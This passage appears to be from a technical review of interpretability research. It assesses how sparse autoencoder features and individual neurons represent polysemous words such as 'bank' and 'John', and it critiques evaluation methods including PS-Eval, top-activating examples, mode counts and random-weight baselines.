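*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an SAE uses different features for different senses of a word and the same feature for the same sense. Its test, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs, as in "an open space in the jungle" and "the space between his teeth", and different meanings in the other half, as when one sentence is about outer space. For each pair, the test checks whether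 the same SAE feature has the highest activation at the target word in both sentences.

They ran the test on publicly available SAEs for three models. The second column below is their recall, and the third is 100 percent minus their specificity:

| Model | Same strongest feature, same sense | Same strongest feature, different senses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
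| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

In GPT-2, the strongest feature is clearly more likely to change when the word's sense changes, but it still stays the same in most pairs with different senses. In the other two models, the gap between same-sense and different-sense pairs is 4 percentage points. With 556 pairs of each kind, that is about 1.5 standard errors, so the strongest feature in these models may not depend on sense at all.

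The team also trained its own SAEs on GPT-2. In layer 4, accuracy rose from 60 percent with about 6,000 features to 67 percent with 49,000, then fell to 66 percent with 98,000. This fits the collision analysis, in which going from 32,000 to 128,000 features made little difference. Fereidouni and colleagues found higher concept separability with 65,000 features than with 16,000 on all five datasets, but their classes were categories such as topics and parts of speech, not senses of one word.

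PS-Eval has some of the same weaknesses as the collision ratio. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that a feature that is strongest in both sentences may have nothing to do with the target word. One of their SAEs, which used the JumpReLU activation function, had the same strongest feature in 99.5 percent of same-sense pairs. Its precision of 50 percent implies that this was just as common when the senses differed. A dense feature that is nearly always the strongest would produce this result.

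Specificity alone is no better, because an SAE whose features fire at random scores almost 100 percent. The team found that specificity was higher in deeper layers, and higher in SAEs trained on attention outputs than in those trained on MLP outputs or the residual stream. The attention SAEs were also worse at using the same feature for the same sense, so part of their higher specificity may come from that inconsistency.

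The comparison of activation functions is also hard to interpret. Minegishi and colleagues rank them by F1, which combines recall and precision, and report that standard ReLU does best, with 0.76 in layer 4. The newer designs scored between 0.62 and 0.67, no better than an SAE with one feature that is always strongest, which would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and therefore an F1 of 0.67. The team also trained its SAEs by default on text from the same dataset it used for testing, so the ReLU score may not carry over to SAEs trained on general text.

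Some individual features do separate a word's senses. For "space", the strongest feature in the astronaut sentence favoured next tokens such as "flight" and "gravity", while the one in the sentence about teeth favoured "Layout" and "occupied".

### Features for single tokens

Many SAE features detect word forms, and there is stronger evidence for this than the blindness counts. Dooms and Wilhelm fed GPT-2 each token on its own and recorded which features responded in a widely used SAE for the residual stream. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70 percent reconstruct common token pairs. When they examined the first 21 features in layer 8, more than half responded to a single token or a small set of tokens, such as "Pier", "told", and "recipe" with "recipes".

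They attribute this to the training data. An SAE learns to keep its average reconstruction error low, and a few tokens and short phrases make up a large share of any text. Because the current token also predicts much of the residual stream, giving a common token its own feature is an easy way to reduce the error.

Larger dictionaries can hold more of these features. In the smallest SAEs that Dooms and Wilhelm compared, features rarely responded to only one token or a few. Features in medium-sized SAEs responded to several tokens, and those in the largest responded to specific tokens. This may help explain why the collision ratio does not fall with size, since a new feature for " bank" fires for both senses of the word.

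Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is the lookup table with one vector per token. In the SAEs with a table, fewer than 5 percent of features responded to any single token. They also rated 20 features from each SAE, without knowing which SAE the features came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). With the table, the average rating rose from 1.7 to 3.0 in one design and from 1.1 to 2.9 in another, while the features stayed about as consistent. Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary, and they did not test whether the new features separate word senses.

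The table moves the word-form signal to a different part of the SAE but does not remove it from the model. A full description of what the model represents at " bank" must include both the active features and the table's entry for " bank".

### When a feature for a word is a fault

Suppose the activations at "bank" are the sum of a direction w for the word and a direction for the subject, l for lending or r for rivers. All three have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE could describe these activations exactly in two ways:

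| Features in the SAE | Active on "bank" as lender | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| w, l and r | w and l, at 1 each | 2 |
| (w + l)/√2 and (w + r)/√2 | the first, at √2 | 1.41 |

The standard way to train an SAE is to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of activations. The penalty favours the second description, which has a feature for each sense and none for the word. But that description uses more features when many words share the same subjects. For 400 words with two senses each and 50 subjects, it needs 800 features, compared with 450 for separate words and subjects. Whether an SAE has one feature for "bank" or two can depend on the penalty and the size of the dictionary, even for the same model.

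In this example, a feature that fires on every "bank" describes the model correctly, because the model represents the word separately from the subject. The feature is also correct where the model has not yet resolved which sense of the word applies. It would be a mistake to label the feature "finance" or to count it as a mixture of two concepts.

The SAE is at fault if the model's activations distinguish the two senses but the SAE loses the distinction. To check this, a researcher can train one probe for word sense on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction, then test both on new sentences. If only the first succeeds, the SAE has lost the distinction. If both succeed, other features preserve the distinction, and the feature for the word does not remove it.

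A correct feature can still be unsuitable for a task. Changing how a model handles river banks without affecting lenders, for example, requires a feature that responds to only one sense. For such tasks, Ait Hou and Hwa suggest adding a penalty on word identity to SAE training, but they have not tried it. In the example above, a penalty that eliminated the feature w would leave the SAE with the two sense features, each containing its own copy of the word direction. Those features would make it easier to edit one sense, but they would hide that the model represents both senses partly in the same way.

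## Measuring what a neuron does in the model, and not only what makes it fire

Most scores described so far classify a neuron by the texts on which it fires. But a neuron also adds something to the residual stream, and later parts of the model respond to that. A neuron that fires on two unrelated texts may still perform the same function in both. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, and in Anthropic's Fellows Program published measurements based on what neurons contribute. Both groups concluded that most neurons are simpler than they appear from the texts that activate them.

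### Grouping firings into modes

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its MLP layers consist of many small networks called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and a shared expert runs on every token.

The neurons in this model are gated. A gated neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

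a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a curve much like GPT-2's GELU. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is its list of output weights. If g·x is 5 and u·x is 3, the activation is 14.9. If u·x is −3 instead, the activation is −14.9 and the neuron adds the opposite vector. If g·x is −5, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only −0.1. A gated neuron can therefore fire strongly in two directions, which Goodfire's researchers call its poles.

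To find a neuron's modes, Tigges and colleagues trace a small circuit around each firing, made up of the earlier neurons that drove the activation and the later neurons that used the result. They work out what these subcircuits compute and cluster them, and each cluster is a mode. They treat the similarity of the activating texts as secondary, because two responses that look unrelated may serve the same computation.

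Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had only a few important modes. The team accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Its appendix describes a neuron for "Colorado" with a rare mode for "Tornado". Both words end in "-ado", and eastern Colorado has many tornadoes, so either the spelling or the subject could explain that mode.

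### How much the weak activations matter

Restricting the analysis to strong firings makes sense only if weak firings have little effect. Tigges and colleagues tested this by keeping the strongest activations on each token and setting the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

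inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the 92.2 percent figure leaves out the shared expert. The test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and all of those in the shared one, which together make up about 18 percent of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise.

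The share was higher in dense models, which have no experts. Across the Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The number of neurons needed per token still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. A cut-off that is harmless in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could discard activations that a dense model uses, so anyone who plans to ignore weak activations should repeat this test on their own model.

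The choice of texts may also matter. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire by asking for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The average loss on common kinds of text could hide larger damage on these.

Sparse firing is also not evidence that a neuron represents a single concept. A neuron that fires only on dice and on poetry is polysemantic, even though it is silent on nearly every token.

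### The 90 percent estimate and its thresholds

Cammarata, who also co-wrote *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reported that in preliminary audits of another model, Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neuron poles had one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. An earlier project that Cammarata started, which used GPT-4 to describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

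The models, the tools and the question all changed between these two estimates, so the gap doesn't show how much cleaner newer models are. The estimate for Qwen3-32B also depends on several choices, most of which Cammarata lists in a long note:

- **How weak an activation counts.** A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including weak activations mostly adds related things like these.
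- **Which way the tool looks.** The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" came next. The tool had looked only at the preceding text.
- **What counts as one thing.** An auditor has to decide, for example, whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two.
- **Whether the unit is a pole or a neuron.** A neuron that fires positively on "bank" and negatively on "piano" has one job per pole but two jobs in total. If 90 percent of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one job in only 81 percent of neurons.

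Counting poles separately is reasonable for judging whether later layers can distinguish the two inputs, because the poles add opposite vectors. But the 90 percent is not directly comparable to a score for whole neurons, because the units differ. In the samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons or poles were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations counted. Those samples were small, and Cammarata warns against relying on any single number.

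### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes during training to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The neuron first extended to "diy" through spelling, because "diy" contains "iy", and then to "do it yourself" through meaning, because "diy" abbreviates that phrase. This is a problem for any method that corrects for word form alone or meaning alone. Suppose the neuron still fires on "Riyadh", which also contains "iy". "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" have no useful similarity in spelling or meaning, so they look related only to someone who knows about the link through "diy".

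The number of clusters found in such a chain depends on how the algorithm measures the distance between clusters. For example, "Riyadh" and "diy" might be 0.4 apart, "diy" and "do it yourself" also 0.4 apart, and "Riyadh" and "do it yourself" 1 apart. An algorithm that merges clusters when their closest members are within 0.5 finds one cluster. Foote's rule uses the average distance instead. After it joins "Riyadh" and "diy", their average distance to "do it yourself" is 0.7, which is above 0.5, so it stops at two clusters.

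A history of small, sensible steps makes the neuron less mysterious, but it doesn't settle how many things the neuron responds to now. Relatedness is not transitive, and a long enough chain can connect almost any two concepts. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese summary of the essay, gives an example that runs from rapeseed flowers through yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. Because explaining a chain afterwards is much easier than predicting it, a researcher could test the idea by predicting a neuron's next offshoots from an early stage of training, before seeing the later stages.

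### "John" the password cracker and John of the Gospel

Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output by interpreting the neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

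The claim that 99 percent of neurons add a vector that stands for one concept is much weaker than the claim that 99 percent fire for only one concept. A neuron that fires on both dice and poetry adds the same vector each time, so it counts toward the 99 percent if that vector stands for one concept. The remaining 1 percent are neurons whose vector combines unrelated concepts.

Their main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It makes "John" more likely after a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and after one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An existing automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention "John". The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds its output vector w with the sign reversed. Looking up the tokens that w promotes would therefore give the wrong answer about which tokens the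 neuron makes more likely.

From its inputs, this neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and the Bible. From its output, it has one simple job. But "John" is a word form, and here it refers to a piece of software and to an evangelist. The question raised by "bank" therefore returns on the output side:

| What the neuron makes more likely | Count if outputs are words | Count if outputs are meanings |
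|---|---|---|
| "John" the tool, "John" the evangelist | 1 | 2 |
| "bank" after "savings", "bank" after "river" | 1 | 2 |
| "lender", "creditor" | 2 | 1 |

Counting words is easier to justify on the output side than on the input side. Training rewards a language model for predicting the right token, whatever the token means. Layer 28 is near the end of this 32-layer model, where much of the remaining work is choosing that token, so using one neuron for "John" is efficient. The argument is weaker for a neuron in an early layer, because many later neurons may still use its output to represent what the word refers to.

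A list of promoted tokens cannot settle the matter, since it consists of word forms. It will make a neuron that promotes "bank" in both senses look monosemantic. The four conditions that Ait Hou and Hwa used for inputs could be adapted to test it:

| Prompt | Next word | What it shares with the first prompt's next word |
|---|---|---|
| "She opened a savings account at the" | bank | – |
| "He asked for a loan from the" | bank | Word and meaning |
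| "They moored the boat at the river" | bank | Word only |
| "The borrower still owed money to the" | lender | Meaning only |
| "He sat down and played the" | piano | Neither |

For each prompt, the researcher would remove the neuron and measure how much the probability of the next word falls. The neuron promotes the word if removing it makes "bank" less likely in all three cases but doesn't make "lender" less likely. It promotes the meaning if removing it makes both "lender" and "bank" in the sense of a lender less likely, but not "bank" in the sense of a riverside. Each condition would need many prompts, for the same reasons as with sense selectivity.

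Mode counts face the same choice, because a subcircuit has an input side and an output side. A "bank" neuron and the "John" neuron are mirror images in this respect. The same token drives the "bank" neuron in both senses, but different later neurons may use the result, some concerned with loans and others with rivers. Different subjects drive the "John" neuron, and the result is the same word:

| Neuron | Modes by what drives it | Modes by what uses its output |
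|---|---|---|
| Fires on every "bank" | 1 | 2 |
| Promotes "John" | 2 | 1 |

Clustering whole subcircuits requires weighing the two sides against each other. If two firings share one link and each has one link of its own, their cosine similarity is 0.5 when all the links are equally strong, and 0.9 when the shared link is three times as strong as the others. The same neuron could therefore be counted as having one mode or two, depending on the strength of the links and the similarity cut-off.

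### Descriptions that predict firing

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe each neuron in writing. A judge model that read a description was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages where the neuron fired from random text.

Using random text for comparison makes this test fairly easy to pass. Suppose a neuron fires on every "bank", 90 percent of its firings concern lenders, and its description is "banks that lend money". In a test with equal numbers of firing and random passages, the judge would miss the passages about riverbanks, which are 10 percent of the firing passages, and get nearly everything else right. The judge would be about 95 percent accurate, even though the neuron detects the word "bank" in either sense. Passages about lenders that avoid the word "bank" would expose the error, but they are rare in random text.

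The team's other tests are more demanding. In one, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values that a model had simulated from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. This measure weights errors by how much they affect the model's predictions, which the correlation used for earlier explanation scores does not. In another test, a model used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description captures something that drives the neuron, though it could still miss a second, weaker concept.

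### Circuits with few neurons

If models spread each feature thinly over thousands of neurons, no small set of neurons should be able to perform a task. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher score than "is", and the measure m is the difference between the two scores.

They first estimated how much each neuron contributes to m. They compared its activation v on the original sentence with its activation on a version where the subject's number is switched, and multiplied the difference by the effect of a small change in the neuron:

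contribution = Δv × ∂m/∂v

They computed the slope ∂m/∂v with a method called RelP, which treats the model's curves and attention patterns as fixed for that sentence. They then kept the neurons with the largest contributions, replaced all others with their average activations, and calculated

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every neuron has its average value. If the full model's m is 4, the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the averages give 0, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula with only the circuit replaced by averages, and should be near 0.

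About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both scores, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons. With RelP, circuits of neurons were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Earlier work had found neurons much worse than SAE features, partly because it used the MLP's output, which sums the contributions of all neurons. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output.

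Arora and colleagues also traced how the model answers two-step questions, such as finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate step from city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

These results are evidence against the idea that features are always spread across many neurons. But a neuron that tracks plural subjects in these sentences could do something unrelated in others, so the results don't show that the neurons in a circuit are monosemantic. The three Pythia neurons that together identify "social security" would form a very small circuit for that term, although each also fires on unrelated word sequences.

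### Few modes and few concepts are different claims

A mode is a role in the computation, and a concept is something the neuron responds to or represents. The two counts can differ in either direction:

| Neuron | Modes | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Marks every "bank" for later layers | 1 | 1 if features are words, 2 if they are meanings |
| Promotes "John" on several subjects | 1, judged by its output | 2 or more, judged by its inputs |
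| Fires on French text, and helps both to continue it in French and to answer "What language is this?" | 2 | 1 |

Goodfire's results therefore don't contradict a low score from a method that compares the subjects of activating texts. A neuron can have one mode and still score as highly polysemantic under PRISM. Which count to use depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to predict what happens when a neuron is removed needs to know its modes, while one who wants to use it to detect texts about password cracking needs to know that it also fires on the Gospels.

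Shone and Dunlap used neurons as detectors, choosing them both by what makes them fire and by what they contribute. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Does superposition still explain anything?

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons that made the idea popular, which were in an image model called InceptionV1. Cammarata thinks a network short of neurons makes each neuron's concept broader, so that one neuron covers many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts. To test this, according to Leiphone, Cammarata cut a layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons remained interpretable, and one of them replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

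This is a weaker test of superposition than it seems. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, superposition occurred only for features that were rarely active. Curves occur in nearly every image, though not at every position, so the theory gives little reason to expect superposition among curve detectors. Rare facts in a language model would be a better test.

The evidence from language models is also consistent with superposition. Interference between overlapping features should produce many weak activations that carry little information, and removing them should do the model little harm. The 92.2 percent result fits that prediction as well as it fits Goodfire's account. It would also fit if neurons had rare modes. If every neuron had one dominant mode and five rare, unrelated ones, the dominant mode would account for nearly all of each neuron's effect, yet the layer would represent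 six times as many features as it has neurons.

In GPT-2, by contrast, *Darkness Visible* sorted neurons by function and identified 27 that route information, but classed about 3,040 others, nearly a full layer, as entangled. It predicts that SAEs will be most useful for these entangled neurons. The 90 percent estimate comes from a far larger model, so the GPT-2 result may reflect an older model or less powerful tools.

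More direct evidence could come from compressing a layer whose features are known. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy a sparse layer of 8,192 from a language model. The copy's normalised squared error was 0.078, so a layer one eighth as wide can reproduce most of what the original does. Superposition requires this, but the narrow layer could also have merged related neurons or skipped unimportant ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes more generally that several mechanisms are compatible with having far fewer neurons than features.

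Some features may correspond to combinations of neurons, even if most neurons are easy to describe. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are trained to imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of rarely active features. The paper describes many of these features as "neurons in disguise". But circuits made of transcoder features can be more compact than circuits of neurons, possibly because one feature replaces several neurons that fire together.

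Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not among MLP neurons. If both used it, interference would create too much noise, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the savings. Linsefors also cites a result in which splitting a model into parts gave fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. This view is compatible with most of Goodfire's results, and it would mean that polysemantic neurons are little evidence of whether a model uses superposition elsewhere.

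If recursive generalization explains why concepts share a neuron, those concepts should be more closely related than concepts drawn at random, at least through a chain of intermediate steps. If superposition explains it, they should mainly be concepts that rarely occur together. A fair comparison would include rare modes and separate word form from meaning, since "iy" and "diy" are related in form, while "diy" and "do it yourself" are related in meaning. As of 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai was planning a labelling study to test the 90 percent estimate.

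## When shared tokens make a neuron look simpler than it is

A shared word can make a neuron look as if it mixes unrelated concepts, but it can also hide a real mixture. If every text a researcher inspects contains the same word, a neuron that responds to several unrelated things looks like a detector for that word.

### A neuron with three triggers

Suppose that a neuron fires on three words in a corpus of 10 million tokens:

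| Word | Activations | Average | Firings | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " bank" | 8 to 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| " violin" | 4 to 6 | 5 | 900 | 4,500 |
| " glacier" | 2 to 4 | 3 | 1,500 | 4,500 |

The token " bank" accounts for only 29 percent of the neuron's firings, but the 20 texts with the highest activations all contain it. An evaluator applying the 80 percent rule would therefore pass the neuron as a detector for that word. Foote's clustering would also find a single cluster, because it keeps only texts that reach 75 percent of a neuron's maximum activation, a threshold of 7.5 here.

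An explanation score would not reveal the mistake either. Over the whole corpus, the description "the word 'bank'" correlates at about 0.83 with the neuron's activations, because strong activations affect the correlation most. If the test set consisted of top-activating texts and random ones, the score would be close to 1, since only about one in 65 random excerpts of 64 tokens contains " violin" or " glacier".

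The neuron's activations on those two words are high relative to its activations on all tokens. It fires on only 3,400 of 10 million tokens, so even its weakest firing on " glacier" is above its 99.9th percentile. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest few percent of activations, but that range includes all of this neuron's firings, so their result gives no reason to look only at the top 20 texts.

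Some evidence suggests that real neurons behave like this. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined seven polysemantic GPT-2 neurons on 14 classes of text. For most of the neurons, the classes had different average activations, and their activations overlapped only partly. The top texts for such a neuron would come mainly from whichever class has the highest activations. Seven neurons are too few to show how common this is.

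*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes an image model that had learned a known bias. Images with moderate activations revealed the bias, but the most activating images did not.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method for naming image neurons automatically, gives more ambiguous evidence. For the most interpretable neurons, the names fitted the top 0.1 percent of images quite well, but images from the top 1 and 5 percent were often only slightly related. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable. If 0.2 percent of the images in a dataset show a violin, at least 80 percent of the top 1 percent must show something else, even for a perfect violin detector. Sampling texts or images by how strongly the neuron fires is therefore better than sampling them by rank.

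### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The top examples also depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT. Their "neurons" were not MLP neurons. They were the 768 entries of the final-layer vector at the marker that opens each text, a vector that researchers often use to represent a whole sentence. For neuron 221, the top sentences in three of the corpora suggested three different interpretations:

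| Corpus | Sentences | Examples of top sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | 58,645 | Historical events, each sentence opening with a date |
| Novels | 198,085 | Someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The team then had two annotators look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not how the team had chosen it:

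| How the team chose the sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the corpora. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 entries, produced a clear pattern in their top ten sentences just as often as neurons did. Such a pattern is therefore no evidence that a neuron is a special unit.

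Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the geometry of the sentence vectors. Each corpus occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could distinguish the four corpora with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. A few unusual sentences also appear in the top ten for many neurons. In the Quora corpus, the most isolated 1 percent of sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten places, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the team left such sentences out.

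Annotators contributed as well. One found patterns at a rate of 0.56 per set and another at 1.6.

Some relationships between neurons and tokens did hold in every corpus. The team divided each neuron's activations into five levels and checked whether a token became steadily more or less common from one level to the next. This was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron-token pairs within a single corpus and 1.9 percent in all four, roughly four times what we would expect if the corpora were unrelated. A neuron can therefore have a stable connection to a word even when its top ten sentences do not show that connection.

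The illusion may be weaker for MLP neurons, because their axes are a privileged basis and should differ more from random directions than the entries of BERT's output do. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons promoting one particular next token should also be less prone to it. The paper used The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and found that the top prompts for each neuron it checked came from at least two of them. This check is easy to run, but neurons can pass it easily because two of those datasets may contain similar text.

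In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap still cited explanations that change with the dataset as one reason researchers had moved away from neurons. That month, testingthewaters asked which prompts and documents Goodfire's results came from.

### Neurons behind a router

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router partly determines which text a neuron is measured on, because a neuron in an expert runs only on the tokens sent to that expert. Suppose a neuron's weights would make it fire on eight unrelated words, but the router sends only two of them to its expert. The neuron then fires on only those two, whereas a neuron with the same weights in a dense model would fire on all eight.

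inneratom-ai tested how much this matters. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens the router had sent them. The study then sorted the same tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective with the k-means groups. Much of the apparent selectivity in these models therefore comes from sorting the tokens, and a generic method of sorting has nearly the same effect.

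The study does not include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model behind Goodfire's claims. The choice of expert depends much less on token identity in that model, so the result may not hold there.

The router is part of the model, so if it never sends " violin" to an expert, that expert's neurons don't respond to " violin" when the model runs, and someone predicting their behaviour can ignore the word. The check matters when a researcher compares expert neurons with dense ones, or concludes that the neurons themselves have become more specialised.

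Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) draw such a conclusion in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained sparse probes for 58 concepts on 12 models and compared mixture-of-experts models with dense ones that use a similar number of parameters per token. Probes did better on experts throughout, and the gap was largest for probes that used a single neuron. Probes even did better on OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, than on a dense model from the same family with 7 billion. They also did better on models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts.

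Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens it received, and they acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. This could account for some of their results:

- **Narrower sets of tokens.** Sparser routing gives each expert a narrower selection, so the filter alone could make neurons look cleaner in sparser models.
- **Small tests.** The team began with 5,000 tokens per concept. In a model that uses 6 percent of its experts per token, an average expert receives about 300 of them, and a quarter of those, about 75, are for testing. The team reports the best expert in the best layer, and the best of many small tests tends to be too high.
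- **Unbalanced classes.** The 5,000 tokens were half positive and half negative, but the router can change that. If 90 percent of an expert's tokens are positive, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron.

Running the same probes on dense neurons, with the tokens sorted into k-means groups of the same sizes, would show how much of the gap remains.

The figures from inneratom-ai on how many neurons a model needs per token cover 23 open models, 17 of them dense, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four dense families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. From the smallest to the largest model, the number rose 1.4-fold in Granite, 2.3-fold in OLMo, 6.1-fold in Qwen3 and about 20-fold in Gemma 3, which spans the widest range of sizes. These figures do not measure how many things each neuron responds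 to.

### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, but its neurons can still look like word detectors. Suppose we fill the input weights of a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 with random numbers and set its constant b to zero. The token term u·e is then roughly normally distributed over the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, so the neuron's sum is positive for about half of them. The highest value is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the mean and about 0.2 standard deviations above the second highest. If the context changes the sum by much less than this gap, and the top token is common enough, the top 20 texts all contain the same token, so the neuron looks like a detector for one word even though about 25,000 arbitrary tokens activate it.

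Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with SAE features. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

| Version | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Randomised, with embeddings | Replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
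| Randomised, without embeddings | The same, but kept the trained token vectors |
| Untrained | Used the model's weights from before training |
| Control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred |

A language model described 100 features from each SAE. It then read texts with some tokens marked and judged, from the description, whether the feature was really active on those tokens. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The trained version differed more from the randomised one in the smallest model, which is consistent with the clear difference Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer model.

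Only the control lacks a fixed vector for each token, so a consistent vector seems to be enough for good scores, even if everything after it is random. The examples support this. In layer 12 of the untrained model, one feature fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and sports shoes. Another, in layer 4, fired on "papers" in the sense of sandpaper, essays and car documents. In a randomised model, a feature fired on "Christian" both in the name of Hans Christian Andersen and in a phrase about church leaders. All three fired regardless of the word's meaning, so a unit that does the same in a trained model need not have learned to detect the word form.

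The feature for "Christian" also has a poor description, which mentions proper nouns, objects, places, religion and technology but not the word "Christian". A reader would probably think the feature mixed several concepts.

The entropy of the triggering tokens, which is low if a feature's activation is concentrated on a few tokens, did distinguish the versions. It rose with depth in the trained models but was generally lower in the randomised ones, whose features did not become more complex in later layers. Randomised features with higher entropy tended to have worse explanation scores. Only the trained model also had features with both high entropy and high scores, which fire on many different tokens for a reason that the description captures.

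#### Random parts in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. On Gemma 2 2B, ordinary SAE features had an average explanation score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. Features whose output directions had to stay near random starting points scored 0.88.

That near-tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature counted as "near" its starting point if their cosine similarity was at least 0.8. A vector can meet that threshold and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction it has learned. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could have changed these features substantially.

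Freezing the SAE's input weights is a stricter test, since training can then change only the threshold at which each feature fires and what it contributes. About 30 percent of the features in these SAEs still scored above 0.7. At one setting, the single best feature for a concept such as sentiment or language was 65 percent accurate in SAEs with frozen input weights, compared with 70 percent in ordinary ones. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The same applies to a search through a model's neurons for the best match.

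### Checking a neuron that looks simple

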